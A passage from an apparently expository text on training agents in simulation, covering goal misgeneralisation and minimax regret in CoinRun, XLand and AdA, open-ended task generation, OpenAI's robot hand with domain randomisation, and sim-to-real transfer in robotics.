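Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location even when the cheese's position varied over a small area, and stopped only when the area was quite large. So no fixed amount of variation is always enough. The experimenters also knew what to vary because they had created the regularity themselves, whereas a designer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always on the right has no reason to move it.

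### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Instead of relying on the designer to notice, a program could search for levels in which the agent does badly and train it on those. It should not simply choose the levels with the lowest scores, because some levels may be impossible. A better measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. For an agent that always runs right, three invented levels, with a score of 1 for getting the coin, would compare as follows:

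| Position of the coin | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On a ledge that the agent runs past | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can learn about its goal only from the second level, which is also the only one with any regret. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across levels. One part of the system keeps choosing high-regret levels while the agent learns to do better on them.

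*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved two results about this method. Because training rarely finds the very best policy, both results assume only that it gets within some small amount ε of the best.

1. Ordinary training, which maximises the average score, can end with the wrong goal if the fraction α of levels that separate the goals is no larger than ε. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that fails every such level loses at most α on average, so it is still within ε of the best.
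2. Minimax regret training can't end this way. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε on any level, and so at most ε on any mixture of them.

If ε is 0.02, for example, ordinary training could produce an agent that always ignores a moved coin, as long as the coin had moved in at most 2% of levels. An agent from minimax regret training would lose at most 0.02 on average, even if the coin had moved in every level.

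Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried practical versions in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The best method edited high-regret levels to make similar ones and could calculate the best possible score exactly. Agents trained with it learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

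Outside simple games, nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the system has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the editing method did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the agent rarely achieved a high score there by luck. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the system trained the agent too little on those levels.

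Two papers also describe problems with estimating regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) say that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments, and that their own estimate did better. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites another paper's argument that regret estimates become unreliable when rewards are rare, as they are in CoinRun.

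*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, rather than choosing them by regret. This may teach skills well, but it could miss a wrong goal. If an agent runs past the coin every time in some level, it never solves that level, so the system would not select the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this approach on goal misgeneralisation.

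Choosing levels by regret isn't always the best way to train skills either. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared ways of choosing training terrain for simulated four-legged robots. A terrain curriculum was among the best methods in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test. Replaying randomly generated levels with high estimated regret was never among the best, although it improved on plain random choice on two robots. The ranking also depended on the test. For one robot, a different method would have ranked first if the only test had been on random levels like those in training.

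### What a search can't find

Even with perfect estimates, the guarantee covers only levels that the system can produce. When none of the original levels distinguished between the goals, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some that did. It also relied on a score that was correct in those levels. A designer who had not imagined a coin in the middle of a level might have written a score that rewarded reaching the end. An agent that ran past the coin to the end would then have zero regret, so a search for high-regret levels would not reveal the problem.

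Armstrong and colleagues, partly based at the company Aligned AI, instead used information from the new environment. Their program observed 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two possible goals. A person looked at an example of each and chose the right one. After further training on the new levels, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of tests, up from 59.13%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

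The person's choice supplied one bit of information, which was enough because the program had already narrowed the possibilities to two. But an agent that moves from a simulator to a street or an office may have learned many regularities that don't hold there, and its designers would first have to find out which ones it relies on.

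## XLand: training on a very large set of goals

In CoinRun the goal never changed, so an agent could score well without knowing what the goal was. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world where the goal changes from task to task and the agent is given a description of it. Suppose each task asks the agent to hold one of twelve kinds of object. An agent that ignored the description and always fetched the purple sphere would succeed in only one task in twelve. If a broad enough set of goals forces a general ability to emerge, agents trained in XLand should develop it.

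### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task has three parts.

- The *world* is a landscape of tiles at different heights, joined by ramps, with loose objects lying about. The objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.
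- The *game* gives each of up to three players a goal.
- The *co-players* are the policies that control the other players.

A goal consists of simple statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black pyramid is on the orange floor". Statements joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. The agent has 900 steps over two minutes and earns a point for each step on which its goal is true. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

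A goal can have up to three options, each made of three statements from a set of about 200. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three statements from 200, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ goals with three options and about 5 × 10³⁶ two-player games, each defined by a pair of goals. Stooke and colleagues report more than 10³⁷ games, slightly more than their own formula for the maximum gives. Their formula for the minimum, which accounts for differently worded goals that mean the same thing, gives about 2 × 10³⁴, which is still too many to train on more than a tiny fraction of them.

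### A puzzle with three cubes

In one task that Stooke and colleagues wrote by hand, the agent is in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal has a single option made of three statements:

near(black, purple) and near(yellow, purple) and not near(black, yellow)

Each statement can be true or false, which makes eight combinations, and only one earns points. Pushing all three cubes together fails because the black and yellow cubes are then near each other. The agent can solve the puzzle by placing the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle. If "near" means within a metre, it could put the black cube 0.8 metres to one side of the purple cube and the yellow cube 0.8 metres to the other, leaving the black and yellow cubes 1.6 metres apart. Very few arrangements of three cubes in a large room satisfy the goal, so an agent is unlikely to solve the puzzle quickly by chance.

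The agent can't see its score, so it has to judge from the images whether it has succeeded. It began by bringing the cubes together. After about ten seconds, the yellow and black cubes were too close together. The agent looked at the cubes and started moving them again. About 50 seconds in, it found an arrangement that worked, looked at it and stopped. If the cubes stayed there for the remaining 70 seconds, it earned about 525 of the 900 points.

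An agent that understood the puzzle would have built the line at once. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this agent experiments when it doesn't know what to do. It did recognise when it had succeeded, though. A policy that only shuffled objects at random would have kept going and ruined the arrangement.

### Choosing tasks at the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. Before training on a new task, the XLand system therefore tried it ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task only if:

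1. the agent rarely got a high score
2. the agent usually beat the random policy by some margin
3. the random policy did badly

One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent ever scores more than 450, or on which it fails to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. The team trained several agents at once with different settings, and periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. They repeated this for five generations. After the first, each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In the first two generations, the team rewarded agents for making their goal true and then false again, which encouraged them to explore.

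DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That is about 65 attempts per task.

When Stooke and colleagues switched off task selection in a later generation, performance fell by about 65%. Early in training, agents without task selection or the special exploration reward learned nothing useful. The agent therefore needed both a broad set of goals and an order of tasks it could learn from. An *automatic curriculum*, a program that picks tasks to suit the agent's current ability, provided that order.

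### What the agent could and couldn't do

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. None of the games had appeared in training. The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for humans. Some of these required the agent to make an opponent pick something up.

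One point out of 900 is a low standard, so the team also compared the agent's scores with a reference score from the best mixture of agents the team had trained. The agent's median result was 112% of the reference, and it reached at least 82% on nine tasks out of ten. But these tasks came from a generator very similar to the one used for training, so they mostly measured the generalisation gap.

The 42 handwritten tasks are more informative, because the generator would produce many of them very rarely or never. They included capture the flag, which the agent had never played. The agent averaged 585 points on the full set. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor in a world without ramps, although every training world had the ramps it needed. It threw objects around until, partly by luck, a slab landed against the upper floor, then it froze the slab in place and walked up it.

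The agent failed when a task required several ramps. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was programmed to follow it. In a third kind of task, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't climb out. No training world had contained a place with no way out, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to assume it could never get trapped. It lacked the same knowledge as the mower that drives into a pond to find out what happens.

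Some failures were easy to fix. After about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task with the follower, the agent learned to lead it to the right floor. Across a set of hand-written tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's score from 39% of the maximum to 77%, while agents trained on these tasks from scratch for 30 minutes reached only 9%. Broad training had therefore made new tasks much quicker to learn, at least within the same simulator.

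The agent could also switch goals. In 500 simple tasks, the team changed the goal partway through, which they had never done in training, and the agent did almost as well as if it had started afresh. It had something like the productive desire that, on Jebari and Lundborg's account, training could instil, but this desire covered only goals that could be built from about 200 statements.

### An agent that remembers earlier attempts

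*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) used a second version of XLand to test whether an agent could learn a new task while doing it. The agent was called AdA, for Adaptive Agent. This version added *production rules*, which make objects react with one another. For example, a rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. The system could hide some or all of the rules from the agent, and some rules destroyed objects the agent needed. This version allowed at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

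AdA gets several attempts at each task, called trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state after each trial, but AdA's memory carries over. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA can see the reward it has just received. It chooses actions with a Transformer, a type of neural network that can use a long series of past observations.

A simplified example shows why this kind of training produces a learner. Suppose a room contains three objects, and bringing one particular pair together makes the black cube that the agent needs. Either of the other two pairs vanishes, which ends the agent's chances for that trial. The correct pair varies at random from task to task. Here are the chances of success for a policy that ignores its earlier trials and for one that remembers which pairs have failed:

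| Trial | Ignores earlier trials | Remembers earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 2 |

Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total reward over all the trials, so it favours the second policy. The parameters stay fixed during the test, but the contents of the agent's memory change, and the parameters determine how the agent uses them. The outer training algorithm has in effect produced a second learning algorithm inside the policy, which is called *meta-learning*.

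As with the two-door tasks, variety is essential. If the same pair worked in every training task, the parameters could simply store the answer.

AdA behaved much like the second policy in a real test called Wrong Pair Disappears. Its goal was to hold a black cube, but the world had none at the start. One hidden rule created the cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. In its first trials, AdA tried different combinations. After it found the right one, it collected the objects more efficiently in later trials. When given eight trials, AdA did nearly as well on the last one as an agent that had extra training on the test tasks.

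### How this bears on the information argument

In the simplified example, the agent needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to identify the right pair. Training can't supply this information because the new task's pair is random, so the agent gets it by experimenting, just as the third mower found the pond by looking.

AdA is therefore evidence against part of the argument against simulation, because it shows that training on many tasks can produce the ability to find out missing facts without a designer programming it.

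The answer is incomplete because AdA learned to experiment in a world where mistakes weren't permanent. A dead-end rule could ruin one trial, but the next trial reset everything. Someone learning to handle real chemicals can't reset the laboratory after an explosion. AdA also stopped improving after 13 trials when it was trained with up to six per task. When Bauer and colleagues trained it with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

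### Comparison with people, and the effects of scale

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA and 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks. AdA and the players both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply on most tasks, especially over the first few trials. The players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores.

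AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years at the speed of the game, while the human players had a lifetime of experience handling objects. That experience probably explains why people could solve a task called Spacer Tool and AdA couldn't. The task required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. But AdA also solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

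On 1,000 computer-generated test tasks, AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80%. The team then varied its training:

- *Model size.* The team tried Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger ones scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials. But a 265-million-parameter Transformer that trained from scratch did worse than one with 23 million. It came out ahead only when it started by imitating a smaller, already trained agent.
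- *Number of tasks.* Agents that drew on 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size that drew on 200 million. The larger Transformer gained more, which suggests that it had been overfitting to the smaller set.
- *Choice of tasks.* The best curriculum kept an archive of 1,000 tasks with high estimated regret, the measure described in the section on CoinRun. It estimated regret from how badly the agent had predicted its own future reward. This did much better than choosing tasks at random.
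- *Memory.* A simpler network without the Transformer's way of looking back hardly adapted at all.

### Many combinations of a few ingredients

The set of 25 billion tasks combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and the set of 200 million combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The larger set has 125 times as many tasks but only 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games, all made from the same shapes, colours and relations.

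If adding a fourth colour to the original XLand raised the number of available statements from 200 to 300, the maximum number of two-player games would grow about 1,500-fold. Yet an agent that can carry a purple cube needs almost no new ability to carry a green one. As with Robby's can layouts, the number of tasks is a poor measure of how many different abilities they require.

Bauer and colleagues found some evidence for this distinction. They trained agents on two sets with the same number of tasks but different complexity, and the agents trained on simpler tasks benefited less from a larger network. They also showed AdA demonstrations by human players. Some helped remarkably, but they couldn't make up for what its training tasks lacked.

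The failures in both versions of XLand involved chasms, tools and players who can be led, all of which require something that the generators never or hardly ever produced. XLand also has no text, no liquids and nothing that bends, so its tasks couldn't teach an agent about any of them. The agents did acquire general habits such as experimenting and checking the result, as supporters of broad training would expect. But those habits covered only the variation in XLand and a little beyond it, which is far less than one might expect from the number 10⁴⁰.

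### Inventing environments along with agents

A program that could invent new ingredients would not have this limit. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes building general AI with an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much as possible instead of relying on people to design each part. Clune contrasts this with the usual approach, in which researchers discover dozens or hundreds of components that someone must eventually combine.

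Clune's proposal has three pillars: learning the network's structure, learning the learning algorithm, and automatically generating environments to learn in. AdA is a partial example of the second and third, though people designed its network and outer training algorithm. Clune considers the third the hardest and least understood.

Clune is optimistic because learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in fields such as computer vision, and because evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence. He thinks an AI-generating algorithm is more likely than the manual approach to produce general intelligence first, but he is very uncertain about this. The argument from evolution has the weaknesses described earlier, and Clune acknowledges that he would need a version of evolution that uses much less computation.

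*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019) took a first step towards the third pillar. POET trains two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses, with a separate walker for each course. It starts with an easy course and repeats the following loop.

1. Copy a course that its walker already handles well, and change it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap or raising a step.
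2. Discard the new course if it is too easy or hopelessly hard for the current walkers. Among the rest, prefer courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Give each new course a copy of an existing walker, and train every walker on its own course for a while.
4. Try walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step lets practice on one course prepare a walker for another, without anyone having to know in advance which courses are good preparation. For example, a walker that has learned to lift its feet on stairs may do better on rough ground than one that has practised only on rough ground.

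*Enhanced POET* (2020) compares the hoped-for result to an ever-growing tree of challenges and solutions. In nature, trees with edible leaves created a problem that giraffes and caterpillars both solved, and both then became part of the environment for other species. POET's walkers don't add to their world in this way. Its loop also just rearranges the kinds of obstacle its programmers supplied, so it can find a good order for practising walking but will never produce a course that requires arithmetic.

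### Telling an interesting task from a pointless one

Even a generator with unlimited ingredients would need a way to select worthwhile new tasks. It could produce tasks that require an agent to collect one pebble, then two, then three, and so on. Each task would be new and slightly harder than the last. A curriculum that selects tasks only by whether the agent is improving on them could continue with pebble tasks indefinitely.

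*Enhanced POET* compares environments by how they rank the existing agents. Suppose three walkers score 90, 60 and 30 on one staircase and 80, 50 and 20 on a steeper one. The order is the same, so the second staircase adds little. If the weakest walker does best on a course with wide gaps, that course tests something different. This method doesn't require a new definition of novelty for each kind of environment, but it detects only differences that affect how the current agents rank.

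*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to identify interesting tasks. The model has learned from human writing what people consider worthwhile, so nobody has to define it with a formula. Agents trained on these tasks did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments written as code, which could in principle describe anything a program can simulate.

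Language models are trained on text people wrote, so they contain information about what people care about, such as that cooking a meal matters more to them than counting pebbles. Using a language model to select the tasks brings this information about the real world into the training, which then no longer relies on simulation alone.

### Tasks written by language models

More recent systems use language models both to write the tasks and to solve them. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), a model explores a set of software tools, then writes a task that uses them and a program that checks the answer. A model acting as the solver then trains on the task. The invented tasks may not match what real users want, but the paper argues that training on them can still help if they need the same skills as real users' tasks.

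According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), systems in which one model sets problems for another usually adapt only the tasks, while the environment or the method of checking answers stays fixed. They resemble XLand in this, though they build tasks from a far richer set of ingredients.

Language models still struggle to choose good goals if they have not been trained to do so. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) let an agent set its own goals over a long period, but it kept generating the same tasks, and its behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. The paper suggests that training could correct this, since the model had only learned to solve problems that somebody gave it.

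*Endless Terminals* (2026) provides evidence that training on generated tasks can improve performance on tasks from outside the generator. Its system produces tasks that an agent must solve by typing commands into a computer. Training on them improved models of several sizes, and the gains carried over to TerminalBench 2.0, a test put together by people. But the trained models solved none of the tasks in mathematics, machine learning or model training, possibly because the generator had produced too few tasks in those areas. The system also relies on a leading AI model to validate its tasks, which limits how novel they can be.

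*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) measured how transfer changes with distance from the training tasks. It generates environments from mechanisms with known solutions, and the agent has to work out how each mechanism behaves. Training raised the average score by 0.56 on new examples of the kinds of task in training, and by 0.63 on unfamiliar but closely related kinds. The gains fell to 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups of tasks that required a different structure of decisions or restricted how much the agent could probe the mechanism.

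The same model did better on three tests from outside the generator. It gained 2.84 points on a test of using software functions, and its score for planning trips rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a long simulation of running a shop, it completed all five runs and on average did 3.4 times as well as before training. Five runs are too few to give a precise figure. But the shop shared no tasks or controls with the training environments, so it is better evidence of transfer than new levels of the same game. All three tests take place in software, however, and the model had learned from human text before it entered any of these environments, so it is hard to tell from the scores how much of its success comes from that text.

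## OpenAI's robot hand: varying the simulator

XLand's agents never left their simulator, so its physics didn't have to match the real world. Accuracy matters a great deal for a robot that trains in simulation and then works in the real world, but every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. In 2019 OpenAI tested whether a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator could solve a Rubik's cube with a real, human-like robot hand.

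### What the hand had to learn

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, to work out the sequence of turns, and trained a neural network only to carry them out. Each goal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. The network earned reward for bringing the cube closer to the goal and 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube.

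A separate network, trained only on computer-generated images, estimated the cube's position from three cameras. The policy trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years over several months of computing.

To measure success, the team had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is just as hard as solving a scrambled one. The scramble took 43 steps: 26 turns and 17 flips. In ten attempts, the best policy completed at least half of the steps six times and all of them twice. OpenAI announced these results as success rates of 60% for a scramble with 15 turns and 20% for the hardest kind, with 26. Ten attempts is a small sample. One attempt ended a single step short of halfway and another a single step short of the end, so slightly better luck would have given 70% and 30%.

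The policy also used sensors built into the cube to measure how far each face had turned. When it had to get this information from the cameras too, it got halfway through the solve in two out of ten attempts and never finished.

Getting a real robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube took OpenAI far longer than solving it in simulation. The simulated hand solved the cube in July 2017, but a year later the real hand could only manipulate a plain block.

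### An average over many simulators

OpenAI found it extremely difficult to measure and model the friction and elasticity of a Rubik's cube. Domain randomisation, the later form of Jakobi's idea, uses many values for such a setting, which avoids having to choose one. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method by training a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. Tobin and colleagues changed the textures, the lights, the camera angle and the number of irrelevant objects for every training image.

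Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) stand for a complete list of simulator settings, such as friction, the cube's mass and the delay before a motor responds. P(λ) is the probability that the training program picks that list, and S(π, λ) is the score of policy π under it. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average:

J(π) = Σ P(λ) × S(π, λ), summed over all the settings λ that the program can pick

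This is the training objective from the first section, with one goal and many environments. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes the hope behind it: with enough variety, the real world could appear as just another variation. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states this as the condition that P(λ_real) must be greater than zero, where λ_real is the list of settings that describes the real world.

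Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the policy falls short of a perfect score by ε on average. Its shortfall in the real world can then be as large as

ε / P(λ_real)

If ε is 0.02 and settings like the real ones make up 10% of training, the policy loses at most 0.2 in reality. If they make up only 1%, it could fail in reality every time. Very wide ranges therefore weaken the guarantee, because settings like the real ones make up less of training. In practice, a policy that handles slightly more and slightly less friction than the real amount will usually handle the real amount too, so it often loses less than this worst case.

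### Widening the ranges automatically

Designers normally choose the ranges by hand, try the policy on the robot and adjust. Akkaya and colleagues replaced much of this work with *automatic domain randomisation*.

1. Start with a single simulated world, using values measured on the real robot where possible. Each setting's range has a lower and an upper end, which are equal at first.
2. In about half of the practice runs, pick one setting at random and fix it at one end of its range. Draw all the other settings from their current ranges.
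3. After 240 such runs at the same end, average the results. If the policy reached at least 20 goals per run, move that end outwards by a small step. If it reached 10 or fewer, move it inwards.
4. In the remaining runs, draw every setting from its range. Train the policy on the experience from both kinds of run.

By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

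The team measured the benefit on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to 50. The table shows the average number of positions reached before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand | Reality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
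| Automatic ranges, longer and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

The two policies trained for 14 days did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the reality gap is small. Each policy had only ten attempts on the real hand, but the difference is too large to be luck alone.

The hand-chosen ranges had worked better a year earlier, when the team tuned them to the hardware of the time. A policy from that project averaged 18.8 positions then, but 4.0 when the team ran it again in 2019, after many changes to the hand.

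Randomisation mattered even more for vision. A network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated images but by 129 degrees in real ones, about as bad as guessing at random. With randomisation, the errors were 7 degrees in simulated images and 8 degrees in real ones.

### Finding out which world it is in

OpenAI's policy had a memory and used the first few seconds to adjust to the cube it was holding. A policy could also handle all these worlds without adjusting, by moving so cautiously that friction and mass hardly matter.

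Akkaya and colleagues examined this in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the team erased the policy's memory mid-trial, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The team also trained a small network to predict the cube's size from the policy's memory. At the start it did no better than chance, but within five seconds the memory held about 0.9 bits of information about the size.

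AdA developed the same ability in XLand. The real robot hand was more likely to fail in its first few moves, as one would expect if it was still adjusting.

The hand could adjust only to differences similar enough to those in its training, but these included some it had never encountered. It could still make several turns and flips while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while somebody poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The team didn't measure how much worse it did.

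### Real measurements inside the simulator

The policy trained only in simulation, but the simulator contained a lot of information from the real hand. The team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found that the fingers moved differently. In the real hand, the two outer joints of a finger don't bend equally. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, then adjusted the simulator's settings until the two hands' recorded movements matched.

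On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, these changes raised the average number of turns on the real hand from 4.8 to 14.3. The samples were again small. But randomisation would not have added the missing tendon to the old simulator, which had no setting for it.

Timothy B. Lee accepts in Understanding AI that a simulator can be good enough for a simple mechanical task like this one, but thinks the difficulty grows exponentially as tasks become more complex. OpenAI's result supports his first point, though a well-funded team needed years to transfer one skill, and a separate program did all the planning.

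### Friction and a loose joint

An invented example shows why only some simulator errors are harmful. A robot finger has to push a block exactly 12 cm. In the simulator, a push of strength F moves the block F/μ centimetres, where μ is the friction. The designer doesn't know the real friction, so she varies μ between 1 and 5.

One policy always pushes with a strength of 24, which is right only if μ is 2. Another starts with a test push of 6. If the block moves 2 cm, μ is 3, so the policy then pushes with a strength of 30 to cover the remaining 10 cm. Training on many values of μ favours the second policy, which will work on a real table with any friction between 1 and 5.

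Now suppose the real finger has a loose joint. The first 3 units of every push only take up the slack, so the block moves (F − 3)/μ centimetres. If the real friction is 2, the test push moves the block 1.5 cm. The policy estimates that μ is 4, pushes with a strength of 42 and sends the block another 19.5 cm.

| Real machine | Fixed push of 24 | Test push, then a second push |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 2, tight joint | 12 cm | 12 cm |
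| Friction 3, tight joint | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| Friction 2, loose joint | 10.5 cm | 21 cm |

The policy with the test push now does worse than the one that never adjusts, because it adjusts as if friction caused everything it observes. Widening the range of μ would not help, because the test push fits a friction of 4 and the second push fits a friction of about 2.2. No single value describes the real machine, so P(λ_real) is zero.

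Once somebody notices the slack, they can add it to the simulator as another setting to vary. A policy that has trained with varying slack can make two test pushes, of 6 and 8 units, and work out both unknowns. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) varies the slack in simulation to train a policy for a real robot hand. The simulated motors produce no force while the joint is within a small distance of its target, and that distance varies from one training run to the next.

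*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking robot on which the usual randomised settings failed. The simulator lacked static friction, which meant the real robot's joints needed extra force to start moving from rest, so the researchers added it and varied it widely.

Akkaya and colleagues also tried to prepare their policy for effects that nobody had thought of. In each simulated attempt, a small network with random weights interfered with the hand's movements and pushed on the cube. This worked better than training an opponent to interfere as harmfully as possible, probably because the random networks were more varied. But the random networks reacted only to the current positions of the hand and cube, while the effect of a loose joint also depends on which way it last moved, so they had to model that effect separately.

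### What transfers now

Walking learned in simulation now transfers well to real robots. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that one controller trained in simulation completed all its tasks on seven types of humanoid robot, though all seven followed commands less accurately than in simulation. The gap was larger on some full-size robots, which the paper attributes to their gearing and looser joints. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a humanoid's position errors were about 40% larger than in a randomised simulator, but it could still dance, walk and march.

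Motors are a common cause of failure. According to *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), simple randomisation works for motors that drive a joint directly or almost directly, because a simulator can model them accurately. Motors with high gear ratios have more slack and friction and are harder to model.

A popular remedy is to record the real motors and train a small network to imitate them inside the simulator. The four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) had serious trouble with the reality gap until its developers did this. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) used only about 50 seconds of recordings per motor. In *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform on which physical machines compete against each other, policies trained with randomisation and idealised motors failed to transfer. Policies trained with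 a motor model built from 12.5 minutes of recordings did transfer, even without randomisation.

Results are more uneven when robots handle objects. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid walked to objects in unfamiliar rooms and picked them up in 73.3% of attempts, although its training used no data from the real robot. With a different image-processing network, it never completed the whole task. Both networks had been trained on huge collections of images before the project began, so the robot's vision was not learned in simulation alone.

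*HuGo* (2026) used language models to write programs that control a humanoid. Its best programs succeeded in 93.3% of real trials on one task and 66.7% on another. A motion-capture system gave the robot the position of everything. Each figure is for the best of three programs on the real robot, so choosing the program also used real-world information.

Robot hands and arms did worse. *UniBYD* (2025) reports success rates above 95% in simulation and an average of 62% on a real hand. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five models on a real arm without further training on it, and the best averaged 25%. That model put a banana on a plate in four attempts out of ten but hung a mug on a rack in only one. The same tasks were also hard in simulation, so the reality gap explains only part of these failures.

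A walking robot depends mostly on its own body and the ground, which engineers can measure and vary, whereas a robot that handles objects depends on the weight, shape and surface of whatever it picks up.

### Levine's argument about substitutes

The roboticist Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, thinks better simulators will not remove the need for real data. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers can supplement experience on real robots but not replace it, and that this limitation gets worse as models get stronger.

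His reasoning applies most clearly to *co-training*, in which a model learns from simulated and real examples together. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity that such training minimises as

L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the model's average errors on simulated and real examples, and α is the share of simulated ones. A weak model can't tell the two apart, so whatever it learns from simulated examples also changes what it does with real ones. A strong model may notice that simulated shadows are too sharp or that simulated objects never flex. It can then learn one rule for simulated scenes and another for real ones. In the extreme case, L_sim affects only the rule for simulated scenes, and a million more simulated examples leave the robot's real behaviour unchanged.

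Engineers who try to hide the differences, for instance by removing detail from the images, may deprive the model of information it needs, and a strong model's main advantage is that it uses such information well.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that a network that can tell simulation from reality will learn separate rules for each. A pilot knows that a flight simulator isn't an aircraft and still learns from it. A network can likewise use the same knowledge of how to grip a cup in both settings and change only what differs, which takes less memory than learning everything twice. Levine's worry is more serious for very large networks, because they have enough memory to learn separate rules.

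### How much real data is enough?

Some researchers report that training in simulation needs little or no real data. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk up to a table and move objects. When the starting position, the table or the objects differed from those in the real demonstrations, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. Without those changes, a model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well as the one trained on 100 real ones.

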